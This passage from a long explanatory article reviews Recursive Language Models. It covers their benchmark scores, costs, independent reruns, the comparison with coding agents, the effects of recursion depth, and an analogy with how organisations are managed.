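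OOLONG is the test closest to the manager's question about customer messages. Its lines are trivia questions, and the model has to work out which of six types each one is. A wrong label or name scores nothing, but a wrong number gets partial credit equal to 0.75 raised to the power of the error. A count that is off by one gets 0.75, and one that is off by ten gets about 0.06.

The researchers made OOLONG-Pairs by writing 20 new questions about the same kind of data. They scored it by F1, a measure that is high only if the list contains most of the correct pairs and few wrong ones. CodeQA is a multiple-choice test with four options, so guessing would score about 25%.

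### The scores

Zhang and colleagues compared the RLM with three other ways of using the same model. The plain model receives the text directly. The summary agent reads the text in pieces and compacts what it has read whenever its context window fills. CodeAct is an agent that can run code and, on suitable tasks, search the text with BM25, a standard method of ranking passages by keyword. Unlike an RLM, CodeAct puts the prompt directly into the model's window.

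| Model and method | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, plain | 24.0%† | 0%† | 44.0% | 0.04% |
| GPT-5, CodeAct | 22.0%† | 51.0% | 38.0% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5, summary agent | 58.0% | 70.5% | 46.0% | 0.01% |
| GPT-5, RLM | 62.0% | 91.3% | 56.5% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder, plain | 20.0%† | 0%† | 36.0% | 0.06% |
| Qwen3-Coder, CodeAct | 24.0%† | 12.7% | 38.0% | 0.3% |
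| Qwen3-Coder, summary agent | 50.0% | 38.0% | 44.1% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder, RLM | 56.0% | 44.7% | 48.0% | 23.1% |

† Some or all runs exceeded the model's input limit.

The jump from 0% to 91.3% on BrowseComp-Plus is the most striking result, but it is also the least informative, because the document collections were too large for the plain model's context window. Even a crude workaround beats zero. In *Coding Agents are Effective Long-Context Processors*, Cao, Yin and colleagues (2026) at Duke University gave GPT-5 a random 100,000 tokens from the full set of documents, and it answered 20% of the questions correctly. They suspect that some of the material was in its training data.

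The fair comparison is with methods that can handle the input at all. Among these, the RLM scored 91.3%, the summary agent 70.5%, and CodeAct with keyword search 51.0%. A lead of 21 percentage points on 150 questions is far too big to be luck. But the summary agent was at a disadvantage because, to save money, the researchers had it write its summaries with GPT-5-nano, while the RLM's sub-calls went to the larger GPT-5-mini. They don't mention a similar saving with Qwen3-Coder, and with that model the RLM leads by less than seven points.

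The RLM's 58.0% on OOLONG-Pairs needs a different explanation, because those texts fit into GPT-5's window. Context rot is part of it, and the length of the answers is probably another part. In one run that Zhang and colleagues print, the model found 131 users who met the condition, which makes 8,515 pairs, or nearly 130,000 characters of user numbers. A plain model has to write all of that out in one reply, while an RLM can return it as a variable. CodeAct with GPT-5, which can also run code, scored 24.7%, while the plain model and the summary agent scored almost nothing.

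Plain GPT-5 scored 24% on CodeQA, according to Dickson's VentureBeat article. That is no better than guessing, because some of the code collections didn't fit in its context window. The summary agent scored 58%, only four points behind the RLM.

Every OOLONG text fits into GPT-5's window, so this test comes closest to measuring context rot alone. The RLM with GPT-5 beat the plain model by 12.5 points and the summary agent by 10.5. With 50 tasks, a score near 50% has a standard error of about seven points, so these leads are encouraging but not very secure. Qwen3-Coder's four-point lead over the summary agent could easily be chance. OOLONG is also the test most like the manager's question, and the best score on it was 56.5%.

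Plain GPT-5 did slightly better than the RLM on texts of up to about 16,000 tokens, and the RLM did consistently better on longer ones. The RLM's answers also got worse as the text grew, but more slowly than GPT-5's. VentureBeat's headline phrase "without context rot" is therefore too strong, and so is TechVerda's claim that the researchers had solved the problem.

*The End of the Context Window War* is further from the truth when it describes small models that never lose accuracy, given the low scores that *Context As An External Variable* reports for RLM-Qwen3-8B.

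In the May 2026 revision, the RLM no longer ranked first on BrowseComp-Plus. OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, scored 94.0% when it could read the documents as files. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.1, scored 84.0% with files and 0% when it received the documents in its prompt. On OOLONG-Pairs, the RLM scored 58.0%, compared with 4.8% for OpenCode and 6.5% for Claude Code. The RLM's clearest advantage is thus on dense texts, where nearly every line matters, rather than on the enormous collections that made headlines.

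The RLM's main results on these five tests come from GPT-5 and Qwen3-Coder, so an article that credits them to GPT-5.2 is wrong. The researchers used GPT-5.2 only in the May revision, on LongCoT-mini, a set of problems that need long chains of reasoning. GPT-5.2 alone solved 38.7% of the problems. The RLM solved 50.6%, or 65.6% when the researchers gave it a long hint on how to break up the problems. Without the hint, the RLM raised the chess score from 36.6% to 93.0% but lowered the mathematics score from 26.0% to 5.6% and the computer science score from 40.4% to 11.0%.

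### What larger windows would change

In 2026, GPT-5's context window is no longer large. Google's Gemini 2.5 accepted a million tokens in 2025, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026, accepts the same number. *The End of the Context Window War* puts the largest window at two million.

A window of two million tokens would still be too small for any of the BrowseComp-Plus collections or the largest code collections in CodeQA. It isn't needed to fit the OOLONG and OOLONG-Pairs texts, which already fit in GPT-5's window. For inputs below about a million tokens, a company that can choose its model no longer needs an RLM to fit the text in, though it might still want one for better answers.

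AWS writes that even the largest context windows are too small for documents that "span millions of characters". At four characters per token, a million-token window holds about four million characters, so many of those documents would fit.

### What a run costs

According to the abstract of the paper's first version, an RLM's cost per query is "comparable (or cheaper)", and Harvey repeated in eWeek that the cost was comparable. The table shows the average cost per run in the researchers' experiments.

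| Model and method | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, plain | $0.13 | – | $0.14 | $0.16 |
| GPT-5, CodeAct | $0.06 | $0.71 | $0.61 | $0.75 |
| GPT-5, summary agent | $1.31 | $0.57 | $0.13 | $0.13 |
| GPT-5, RLM | $0.11 | $0.99 | $0.43 | $0.33 |
| Qwen3-Coder, plain | $0.13 | – | $0.06 | $0.05 |
| Qwen3-Coder, CodeAct | $0.17 | $0.39 | $1.51 | $1.54 |
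| Qwen3-Coder, summary agent | $1.26 | $8.98 | $0.15 | $0.05 |
| Qwen3-Coder, RLM | $0.92 | $0.84 | $0.61 | $1.02 |

With GPT-5, calling the costs "comparable" is fair but generous. The RLM was slightly cheaper than the plain model on CodeQA, twice as expensive on OOLONG-Pairs and three times as expensive on OOLONG. The word doesn't fit the Qwen3-Coder results, where the RLM cost seven times as much as the plain model on CodeQA, ten times on OOLONG and twenty times on OOLONG-Pairs. However, a plain run that costs five cents and gets almost everything wrong is also poor value.

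Dickson wrongly reported in VentureBeat that the RLM cost up to three times less than the summary agent on BrowseComp-Plus. With GPT-5, the RLM cost more, averaging $0.99 a question against the summary agent's $0.57. With Qwen3-Coder, the RLM was more than ten times cheaper. Zhang and colleagues do write "up to 3× cheaper", but in a discussion of costs that leaves out BrowseComp-Plus.

The average cost is also a poor guide to what a single question will cost. On BrowseComp-Plus, the standard deviation of the RLM's cost with GPT-5 was $1.22, more than the average. On OOLONG it was $0.85 around an average of $0.43, while the plain model's cost varied by only two cents. Leaving out BrowseComp-Plus, the median RLM run with GPT-5 was cheaper than the median plain run, but a few very expensive runs raised the average. A company that tried the method on a dozen questions could therefore underestimate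 its monthly bill.

Qwen3-Coder seems to waste work more routinely. Its correct OOLONG runs averaged about 500 sub-calls. The failed run in which it rebuilt a finished list of pairs five times cost $1.12, slightly more than the $1.02 average for that test.

Running times have the same long tail, though the researchers caution that their figures depend on the machine and the speed of the model provider. The slowest runs took extremely long, mainly because the sub-calls ran one at a time. The researchers suggest a time limit, which caps the bill but leaves the user without an answer when a run is stopped.

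Most questions that people put to a chatbot are short, and for those the plain model is cheaper, faster and slightly more accurate. This matters for Dickson's advice to business readers that an RLM could replace the model a company already uses. In *LCM*, Ehrlich and Blackman (2026) call the RLM's disadvantage on short inputs the "short-context penalty", which arises because the harness has to start a session, load the text and run code even when the whole input would fit into the window. They work for Voltropy, which makes a rival system called Volt, and they tested Volt against Claude Code but not against an RLM. They infer the penalty from the RLM's design and did not measure it. A developer can avoid most of the problem by sending short inputs straight to the plain model.

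### Reruns with other models

In March, Wang (2026) published a measurement of the penalty in *Think, But Don't Overthink*. Wang reran two of the tests at the Chinese University of Hong Kong with two open models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. Wang used the first 20 tasks of each test and ran each set-up once.

| Test | Model | Plain | RLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-NIAH | DeepSeek v3.2 | 100% | 85% |
| S-NIAH | Kimi K2 | 100% | 90% |
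| OOLONG | DeepSeek v3.2 | 0% | 42.1% |
| OOLONG | Kimi K2 | 86.6% | 60.0% |

The clearest finding is that the method is slower. Plain DeepSeek took 3.6 seconds on average to find the planted phrase and was right every time. As an RLM, it took 89.3 seconds and missed three of the 20. A second level of recursion made it slower still. Running sub-calls in parallel should shorten some runs, but it won't help when the root model takes many turns.

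Wang presents DeepSeek's rise from 0% to 42.1% on OOLONG as strong support for the method, but the comparison is very weak evidence of how well either version read the text. According to the paper's appendix, plain DeepSeek found the answers but didn't follow the instructions about format. It scored 0% because it wrapped the answers in long explanations, and the scoring accepts only a fixed format.

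Kimi K2's fall from 86.6% to 60.0% is harder to dismiss, though it too can be partly explained. Wang's OOLONG texts were between 1,000 and 66,000 tokens long, and plain GPT-5 also beat the RLM at the shorter of these lengths. Format caused trouble here as well. In one case, Kimi worked for 20 minutes and then returned a line of Python instead of an answer. With 20 tasks and a single run, the exact size of the drop means little, but it does suggest that a model that already handles a text well may do worse as an RLM.

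Results with Qwen models are mixed. *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty* (2026) reports that an RLM with Qwen3-Coder scored 59.8% on CodeQA inputs of at least 131,000 tokens, against 20% for the plain model. The RLM's score is close to the 56.0% in the original paper, but most of the gain remained when the RLM could make no sub-calls.

*Context Language Models* (September 2026) is less favourable to RLMs. It compares several methods on BrowseComp-Plus using Qwen3.6-27B, a much smaller model than Qwen3-Coder-480B, and allows each only 32,000 tokens of context. The paper's own method scored 59.4%. The best of the others, which included an RLM, was a form of compaction modelled on OpenAI's coding agent Codex, at about 53%. In the original RLM paper, the RLM beat compaction on this test with both of the models used there. Whether an RLM beats compaction seems to depend on the root model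 and on how good the compaction is.

### The Duke comparison

Cao and colleagues' test is the most useful independent one because they ran GPT-5 in several ways on the same questions and recorded the costs. They drew 200 questions from each of five tests and set up the RLM exactly as in the original paper. The table gives accuracy or score, with the average cost per question in brackets.

| Test | Average input in tokens | Plain GPT-5 | Retrieval | RLM | Codex |
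|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oolong-Synthetic | 536,000 | 59.2% ($1.42) | 45.5% ($0.05) | 64.4% ($0.92) | 71.8% ($0.19) |
| Oolong-Real | 385,000 | 22.5% ($0.77) | 13.4% ($0.03) | 23.1% ($0.09) | 33.7% ($0.42) |
| LongBench-v2 | 188,000 | 61.0% ($0.43) | 50.5% ($0.02) | 54.0% ($0.36) | 61.5% ($0.13) |
| Natural Questions | All of a Wikipedia collection | 27.0% ($0.13) | 47.0% ($0.01) | 55.3% ($0.63) | 56.0% ($0.11) |
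| BrowseComp-Plus, all documents | 750 million | 20.0% ($0.28) | 65.0% ($0.11) | – | 88.5% ($0.70) |

For the three tests on single long documents, Cao and colleagues gave plain GPT-5 a simple way around its context window. They split any text of more than 200,000 tokens into overlapping chunks, had the model answer the question for each chunk, and then had it combine the answers. The plain model came close to the RLM, which led by five points on Oolong-Synthetic and by less than one on Oolong-Real, but trailed by seven on LongBench-v2, a broad test of reading comprehension. With 200 questions, differences of five to seven points are near the limit of what chance could produce. All three differences are far smaller than the 58- and 91-point gaps reported in the press.

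The Oolong-Synthetic scores are not directly comparable with the 56.5% in the original paper. Zhang and colleagues used only the trivia questions from that test, at a single length. The Duke sample covers the whole test and includes much longer texts.

The RLM did better on cost in the Duke tests. It was cheaper than the plain model on all three tests with single documents, and on Oolong-Real it cost about an eighth as much for the same quality. These results support the claim that RLMs are cheap compared with feeding the entire text to GPT-5. But retrieval was cheaper than the RLM, at a few cents or less, and so was Codex in most cases. On the Oolong-Synthetic questions, Codex cost about a fifth as much as the RLM and scored higher.

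Codex scored higher without necessarily reading more carefully. For one question, it had to find the user who had written the most contradictory pairs of sentences. It wrote a program that looked for words such as "no", "not" and "never", then checked the results and added more patterns, without having a model judge each pair. Such rules cost little to run and beat the RLM's sub-calls on this test, but they would probably do worse on the manager's customer messages, because people word their complaints in many different ways.

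Lumer and colleagues (2026), at the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, tried to get both advantages in *Recursive Agent Harnesses*. They had a GPT-5 agent write a script that hands parts of the text to other full agents, each with its own files and tools. Their system scored 81.4% on 199 Oolong-Synthetic questions, compared with the 64.4% that the Duke researchers had measured for the RLM. They didn't rerun the RLM or measure what their own system cost, and hundreds of full agents are unlikely to be cheap. They also attribute the RLM's lower score partly to an inability to run code. This is wrong, because the root model does little except run code, and only the sub-calls have no tools.

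Their results by length count against the claim that anyone has eliminated context rot. With GPT-5, the system answered every question correctly at 1,000 tokens, 73% at 131,000 and 67% at four million. Each figure is based on only about 15 questions, and the scores rise and fall between lengths, but even this more elaborate design did clearly worse on long texts than on short ones.

The best evidence that the RLM can handle very large inputs comes from Natural Questions, a set of factual questions with a Wikipedia collection to search. Cao and colleagues put the collection at three trillion tokens, which looks like a mistake, since all of English Wikipedia runs to a few billion words. Even a few billion tokens, though, would be some ten thousand times GPT-5's window. The RLM answered 55.3% of the questions, twice as many as plain GPT-5 did with a random sample of the documents. The size of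 the window hardly matters when a question needs only a passage or two and a search can find them.

The original experiments on BrowseComp-Plus used 1,000 documents per question. When the Duke researchers used all 100,000 documents, about 750 million tokens, they left the RLM out because a run would have taken too long. Codex answered 88.5% of the questions on the full set, at 70 cents per question.

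## Is the method new, or a coding agent under another name?

A coding agent is a language model that works on a programmer's files by running commands, writing code and reading the results. Before the MIT paper, agents such as Claude Code could already search files too large for their context windows, process them with programs, and hand parts of a job to helper agents. Several developers therefore asked what the researchers had added besides a name.

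### The objection

The developer of llm-do, a rival tool for building programs out of model calls, makes the fullest case that the method is not new. In the project note *RLM Implementations vs llm-do*, the developer accepts that RLMs work but writes that "none of the ingredients are new". PydanticAI, a framework for building agents, had long let one agent call another, and the coding agents Cursor, Claude Code and Devin all start helper agents. On this view, the researchers found a good way to combine existing techniques.

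The developer also says the method doesn't need a REPL. A coding agent can tell each helper to save its results in a file instead of a Python variable, then combine the files with a short script, so that the main agent sees only the combined result.

A second note, *RLM (Recursive Language Model)*, objects to the benchmarks. One system the paper compares with the RLM is a version of CodeAct that can make sub-calls but receives the whole text in its prompt. With GPT-5 it scored 24.0% on CodeQA, 40.0% on OOLONG and 28.4% on OOLONG-Pairs, far behind the RLM on all three. The developer thinks this comparison flatters the RLM, since no programmer would load a huge file into a prompt instead of reading it from disk in pieces.

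Luna Shi, in the reading note *RLM*, calls the paper's claims "a little too loud" but thinks more highly of the idea. Shi sees the contribution as keeping the prompt outside the model, as an object that code can search and cut up. Recursion is only one of the things the code can then do, so Shi would rename the method "external-memory language-model reasoning". Some readers in online forums also found it odd to call a system recursive when its sub-calls can't start further sub-calls.

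### The authors' reply

Zhang and colleagues don't claim to have invented code execution, external data or sub-calls. They argue that earlier designs put these things in the wrong places. To show this, they print the RLM algorithm next to that of a "deceptively 'similar'" agent, which has all three abilities but lacks three parts of the RLM:

- **The prompt as a variable.** The other agent receives the user's text in its context window, so the text can't be longer than the window, even if the agent can search other data.
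- **Results in variables.** An RLM can build up intermediate results and its final answer in the session. The other agent has to write its answer out itself, which limits the length.
- **Sub-calls from inside the code.** The other agent can run code and can make sub-calls, but only as separate actions. It has to write out every request for a sub-call.

The researchers consider the third part perhaps the most important. In the example of the 20,000 customer messages, the root model could write this:

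```
labels = []
for i in range(0, 20000, 100):
    batch = "\n".join(messages[i:i+100])
    reply = llm_query("Label each message:\n" + batch)
    labels += reply.split("\n")
print(labels.count("delivery"), labels.count("billing"))
```

The function `llm_query` makes a sub-call. The loop makes 200 of them. With one message per batch it would make 20,000, but the root model would write no more code. The replies go into `labels`, and the root model receives two numbers.

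Now suppose the model has to request its helpers one at a time. It writes "label lines 1 to 100", reads the 100 labels that come back, writes "label lines 101 to 200", and so on. If each request takes 30 tokens and each reply 200, the exchange reaches 46,000 tokens after 200 helpers, which still fits in GPT-5's window. But the model has to process the growing exchange again for every new request, which adds up to about 4.6 million tokens, three times the length of the file. With one message per helper, the requests alone would take 600,000 tokens, more than twice the window. Some agents can request several helpers at once, but Lumer and colleagues point out that providers limit the number per turn.

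Omar Khattab, who co-wrote the paper, described a related advantage of RLMs that the llm-do developer accepts as real. When an agent calls a helper as a tool, it has access only to its request and the result. A root model that writes a loop has the whole plan available at once, including how to divide the text and combine the replies. With the file method, the agent works out the same plan over several steps.

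The researchers also distinguish their method from earlier research systems. THREAD and Context Folding let a model decide when to call itself, but the input still has to fit in the model's context window. DisCIPL writes programs that contain model calls, but it writes each program in one go and can't correct it after seeing the results. Zhang and colleagues thus claim a new combination. The llm-do developer agrees that it produces results the separate ingredients don't, so the two sides disagree mainly about how much credit a combination deserves.

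A coding agent is also easy to turn into an RLM. *ypi*, a project inspired by the paper, adds one function to Pi, an existing coding agent that could already run shell commands, so that Pi can call itself. In a 2026 talk on recursive coding agents, published by AI Engineer, the speaker says that the prompt variable "could be a file or many files". According to Lumer and colleagues, by June Anthropic's "dynamic workflows" let a coding agent write a script that starts large numbers of helpers. An agent that can write such a script and return its answer as a file has all three parts of an RLM.

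RLMs and coding agents still differ somewhat in purpose. A coding agent changes files and runs commands with lasting effects, so it may need a person's approval. An RLM is meant only to read text and return text. It also throws its code away after each question, which the llm-do developer considers the most important practical difference. Programmers can test, review and reuse the code that a coding agent saves.

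### Coding agents with the text in a file

The May revision of the paper partly addresses the complaint about benchmarks. The researchers ran the coding agent OpenCode with GPT-5, first with the text in its prompt and then with the text in a file.

| Test | OpenCode, text in prompt | OpenCode, text in file | RLM, depth one |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQA | 18.0% | 64.0% | 62.0% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 0% | 94.0% | 91.3% |
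| OOLONG | 32.0% | 52.0% | 56.0% |
| OOLONG-Pairs | 3.1% | 4.8% | 58.0% |

The critics are right about the first three tests. Moving the text into a file was enough for an ordinary coding agent to score within four points of the RLM. The same change raised Claude Code's score from 12.0% to 62.0% on CodeQA and from 40.2% to 48.0% on OOLONG. On OOLONG-Pairs, however, the file hardly helped, and the RLM stayed more than 50 points ahead.

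Cao and colleagues, the Duke researchers who tested Codex, write that coding agents and RLMs share "the same core intuition" of treating a long text as an environment to explore. In their view, the main difference is that an RLM's instructions push it towards sub-calls, while they gave Codex no advice on how to work.

Cao and colleagues also found signs that a file system has advantages of its own. On 100 BrowseComp-Plus questions, Codex answered 89% correctly when each document was a separate file and 83% when all the documents were in a single file. The six-question difference could be due to chance, but with separate files Codex also searched less, about 18 times per question instead of 31, and picked out specific lines much more often. Cao and colleagues think that coding agents are good at this because they were trained on large collections of code, which programmers keep in folders.

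### Runs without sub-calls

Zhang and colleagues also ran the RLM at a recursion depth of zero, where the root model can run code but can't make sub-calls. The table gives the May revision's scores at each depth.

| Model | Test | No sub-calls | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | CodeQA | 58.0% | 62.0% | 66.0% | 58.0% |
| GPT-5 | BrowseComp-Plus | 88.0% | 91.3% | 92.0% | 92.0% |
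| GPT-5 | OOLONG | 36.0% | 56.0% | 56.5% | 58.0% |
| GPT-5 | OOLONG-Pairs | 43.9% | 58.0% | 65.5% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder | CodeQA | 66.0% | 56.0% | 54.0% | 44.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder | BrowseComp-Plus | 46.0% | 44.7% | 68.0% | 68.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder | OOLONG | 43.5% | 48.0% | 26.0% | 32.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder | OOLONG-Pairs | 17.3% | 23.1% | 19.0% | 21.1% |

On CodeQA and BrowseComp-Plus, removing the sub-calls lowered GPT-5's scores by only three or four points. Qwen3-Coder scored ten points higher on CodeQA without them, and the average cost of a run fell from $0.92 to $0.18. Most of the headline result on very large document collections therefore depends little on recursion.

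Sub-calls matter more on the dense tests. Without them, GPT-5's score on OOLONG fell by 20 points, to below the 44.0% it scored by reading the text directly. The drop makes sense because Python code can count labels but can't identify what kind of question a line contains. Zhang and colleagues saw models fall back on keyword rules when they had no sub-calls.

The OOLONG-Pairs results suggest that sub-calls are not the main reason the RLM beat coding agents on that benchmark. The RLM scored 43.9% even without them, while OpenCode scored 4.8% with the same model and the text in a file. A more likely reason is the second part of the paper's definition, which lets an RLM return its long list of pairs as a variable. A coding agent normally has to write out its reply. The researchers didn't test this separately, but if it is right, a coding agent that could submit its answer as a file would probably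 close much of the gap.

*Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty*, by four Apple researchers, reran three of the tests with and without sub-calls. The next table shows how many points the sub-calls added or took away in each set of experiments.

| Model | Test | Zhang and colleagues | Apple rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | CodeQA | +4.0 | −5.7 |
| GPT-5 | BrowseComp-Plus | +3.3 | −3.7 |
| GPT-5 | OOLONG | +20.0 | +2.5 |
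| Qwen3-Coder | CodeQA | −10.0 | +6.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder | BrowseComp-Plus | −1.3 | +0.8 |
| Qwen3-Coder | OOLONG | +4.5 | +6.6 |

On CodeQA (only 50 questions) and BrowseComp-Plus, every effect changed direction, so these differences are probably mostly noise. On OOLONG, sub-calls helped in all four comparisons, but GPT-5's gain shrank from 20 points to 2.5. The Apple team used GPT-5-mini to judge the answers and set its own time limits, which may explain some of the change.

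The Apple researchers conclude that recursion "is not the primary driver" of the RLM's performance. That is a fair reading of these three tests, but the researchers didn't rerun OOLONG-Pairs, where GPT-5 gained 14 points in the original experiments.

They also propose an alternative called SRLM. The root model attempts a question eight times, and the system keeps the attempts that agree on the most common answer. Among these it favours attempts in which the model reported high confidence and wrote little. With GPT-5 and no sub-calls, SRLM scored 74.1% on CodeQA, 94.6% on BrowseComp-Plus and 60.7% on OOLONG, better than their RLM on all three. But SRLM had eight attempts and the RLM had one. The eight run in parallel, so they take about as long as one but use far more computing. Adding sub-calls to SRLM raised its OOLONG score to 65.5%.

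### Deeper recursion

GPT-5's average score over the four tests rises with recursion depth, from 56.5% without sub-calls to 66.8% at depth one, 70.0% at depth two and 71.0% at depth three. Most of the gain beyond depth one comes from OOLONG-Pairs, which has only 20 questions.

Qwen3-Coder's average changed little, from 43.2% without sub-calls to 41.5% at depth three, but its scores on individual benchmarks changed much more. A second level raised its score on BrowseComp-Plus by 23 points and lowered it on OOLONG by 22. Zhang and colleagues attribute the losses to syntax errors. Qwen3-Coder makes more of them than GPT-5, and at greater depths the sub-calls also write code, so they can make the same errors.

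Wang's experiments with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2 were less encouraging. Going from depth one to depth two lowered DeepSeek's score from 85% to 70% on the planted-phrase test and from 42.1% to 33.7% on OOLONG. Kimi stayed at 90% on the planted-phrase test and fell from 60% to 55% on OOLONG. DeepSeek's average time to find a planted phrase rose from 89 seconds to 344. In one run, it had to find the "magic numbers" hidden in a text but instead listed the magic numbers of nuclear physics (2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126), which came from its training. Wang concludes that deeper recursion makes models "overthink", but each setting had only one run of 20 questions, so most of the drops amount to three answers or fewer.

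Deeper recursion has theoretical support. In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) study a model with two tools. "Call" opens a fresh context for a subtask, and "return" passes back only the answer. They prove that if each context can hold *S* tokens, up to a constant factor, the model can solve any problem that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps exponential in *S*.

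One of their proofs treats a computation as a chain of questions about what each memory cell contains. A cell's contents at one step depend on a few cells at the step before, so the model can call itself to work out those cells, repeating this back to the first step. Each context needs to hold only the input and a short note of the step and the cell, because even a very large step number takes few digits to write.

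Yang and colleagues also prove that no method that keeps all its work in one context can do better than summarization. One level of calls is enough to match this limit, and deeper recursion exceeds it.

This doesn't mean that an RLM will read a long file better at depth three. The theorem assumes that each context can hold the whole input, but people mostly use RLMs when the input doesn't fit. Yang and colleagues say that recursion can't shorten the text a call has to read. The recursion may also have to go exponentially deep, and the model may repeat the same calls many times unless it stores the answers. The limit on shallow recursion also doesn't apply directly to RLMs, because an RLM's Python session can store data and do calculations.

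### Data too large for main memory

A more sympathetic reading is that the idea is old and sound, since it comes from out-of-core (external-memory) algorithms, which programmers have long used.

Sorting is the standard example. To sort 100 gigabytes with ten gigabytes of memory, a program reads ten gigabytes at a time, sorts them and writes them back to disk. It then merges the ten sorted pieces by reading a little from the front of each and repeatedly taking the smallest item, so the entire file never has to be in memory at once.

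The customer-message example works similarly. The context window corresponds to the memory, the variable to the disk, each batch of 100 messages to a piece, and the final count to the merge. Shi thinks the comparison captures the method's key insight, which is that a good plan for moving data can substitute for a larger memory.

The analogy is weaker on reliability. A programmer writes the sorting program once and can prove it handles every item correctly, whereas an RLM's root model writes a new plan for every question and its sub-calls can make mistakes. Shi warns that the root model often uses keywords and prior knowledge to decide where to look, and may systematically miss evidence when a text uses unexpected wording. The plan also depends on the standing instructions. In a test on OOLONG, Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5 divided up the task better and scored higher when its instructions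 included examples of earlier runs, even if those runs were on unrelated tasks.

Ehrlich and Blackman try to make the process more predictable. They call their system, LCM, a "vindication and extension" of RLMs. In LCM, the model calls an operation such as "apply this instruction to every item", and the surrounding program runs the loop, whereas in an RLM the model writes its own loops. They compare this change to the move from GOTO, a command that lets a program jump to any line, to structured loops. It makes the model less flexible but guarantees that the process ends.

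### What "recursive" means

In programming, a recursive function calls itself on a smaller part of the problem. A function that finds the size of a folder, for example, adds up the file sizes and then calls itself on each folder inside. An RLM doesn't quite do this at depth one, where its sub-calls are plain model calls, so the word "recursive" fits better from depth two.

Other researchers use "recursive" for a process inside a neural network. An ordinary transformer, the type of network behind most language models, passes text through a stack of different layers. A recursive transformer passes it through the same layers several times, which adds computing steps without making the network larger. Its "depth" is the number of passes. In *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026), a small model improved up to a depth of 16 and then got slightly worse. In an RLM,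 a depth of 16 would mean 16 levels of model calls. *Recursive Transformers*, an online primer, covers both ideas but places the RLM's recursion outside the network.

"Recursive language model" can also mean a network that reuses its own layers. *Beyond Depth Truncation* (2026) reports that a common test exaggerates the value of depth in a model of this kind by a factor of about two. The finding does not apply to the MIT method, which shares only the name.

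A headline about "recursive" AI may also remind readers of recursive self-improvement, the idea that an AI system could build a better version of itself, which could then do the same. An RLM's root model writes new code for each question, but the model itself stays the same.

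## Can the method serve as a model for organisations?

A root model splits up a job and hands out the parts, much as a manager does, and the researchers make the comparison themselves. In their April 2026 essay, *The Mismanaged Geniuses Hypothesis*, Zhang and colleagues call today's leading models "geniuses" that people manage badly. The essay is about how to run models and makes no claim about how to run a company.

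### The mismanaged geniuses

The best models outperform almost everyone on the hardest exams, such as the International Mathematical Olympiad, yet they struggle with long jobs that look easy to a person. Zhang and colleagues work on the assumption that the fault lies in how people use the models, though it could lie in the models themselves.

The researchers consider human engineers the bad managers. An engineer who builds an agent usually decides in advance how to divide the task, and the design often breaks when the model or the problem changes. The researchers want the model to divide the task instead. They point out that a model can often outline a plan for a problem without having the solution, and that coding agents such as Claude Code already work from such plans.

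Zhang and colleagues' main argument is about training. Models do worse on tasks unlike those they trained on, including tasks that are merely longer. But a long, unfamiliar task may break down into short, familiar ones. If each call gets a familiar piece, and dividing up the task is also familiar, the system can do something that no single call could. Developers would first have to decide which kinds of division a model can express (a loop allows many more kinds than requests made one at a time), then train models to choose good ones. Zhang and colleagues expect this to be much more efficient than continuing to scale up models.

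In the one experiment the essay reports, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model, had to find eight hidden items in a text of a million tokens. As an RLM, it solved almost none of the tasks. The researchers then trained it by reinforcement learning on a much easier version, with one item in 32,000 tokens, and it solved all of the original tasks. The model had learned a way of dividing up text that still worked at about thirty times the length. The result is striking, but both versions are searches for planted items, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model can learn to divide up a different kind of job. The essay also doesn't compare the cost with that of training a larger model.

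The LongCoT-mini results in the May revision of the RLM paper offer some support from another kind of task. GPT-5.2, run as an RLM, solved more of the problems once the researchers gave it a hint on how to break them up. The hypothesis predicts that the same model will do better under better management, though in this case the improvement in management came from the researchers.

### Sub-calls and employees

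The comparison with an office works well for the flow of information. The head of a customer-service department rarely reads every letter, and the root model likewise starts with only a description of the file. Each clerk gets one pile of letters, as each sub-call gets one batch. Both return answers that can be counted, such as "delivery", "billing" or "other".

Companies have layers partly because one person can't take in everything. *Changes in organizational structure brought about by LLM*, an online note, describes middle managers as summarising information on its way up, which slows and distorts it. This summarising is closer to compaction than to what an RLM does.

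Two other sources argue that AI could take over this part of managers' work, though neither is about RLMs. CodeNote's *What Startup CTOs Should Take Away from Block's "From Hierarchy to Intelligence"* summarises an essay in which the payments company Block says one leader can effectively manage three to eight people. The root model in the customer-message example handles 200 sub-calls, but only by giving them all the same instruction, and few people would call it managing if a human sent 200 people the same form.

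United Nations University's *AI Organizations Without Managers* adds that managers slant information to protect themselves, which leaves the chief executive with a sanitised picture. A sub-call doesn't have that motive, but it can still return a wrong label.

Employees also have aims of their own, which can make them harder to manage but are sometimes useful. When Qwen3-Coder rebuilt a finished list of pairs five times, no sub-call reported a problem. Clerks would have complained by the second round, and their manager would have learned that the plan was flawed.

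Clerks also remember things and talk to each other. One who has read complaints for a year may know which depot loses parcels, and two who share an office may notice that they are reading about the same driver. A sub-call has no memory of earlier complaints and doesn't exchange information with other sub-calls. A company also can't hold a sub-call responsible for a mistake, so whoever relied on the answer has to explain it to the customer.

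The analogy is most useful as advice on how to write a request. If the code leaves out the manager's question, a sub-call labels messages without any information about what the labels are for. The reply format also limits what the sub-call can return, so a message about a parcel that caught fire can end up under "other". A manager could reasonably conclude that staff should know what a task is for and have somewhere to write down anything odd. This is old advice, but an RLM makes the reason for it especially clear because a sub-call has no way to get clarification.

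The benchmark scores do not justify reorganising a company. They come from model calls working on problems with known answers, and sub-calls, unlike employees, do not have to be paid, trained or persuaded. It would take studies of companies to show whether fewer managers or narrower jobs would help.

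## Did the method become "the paradigm of 2026"?

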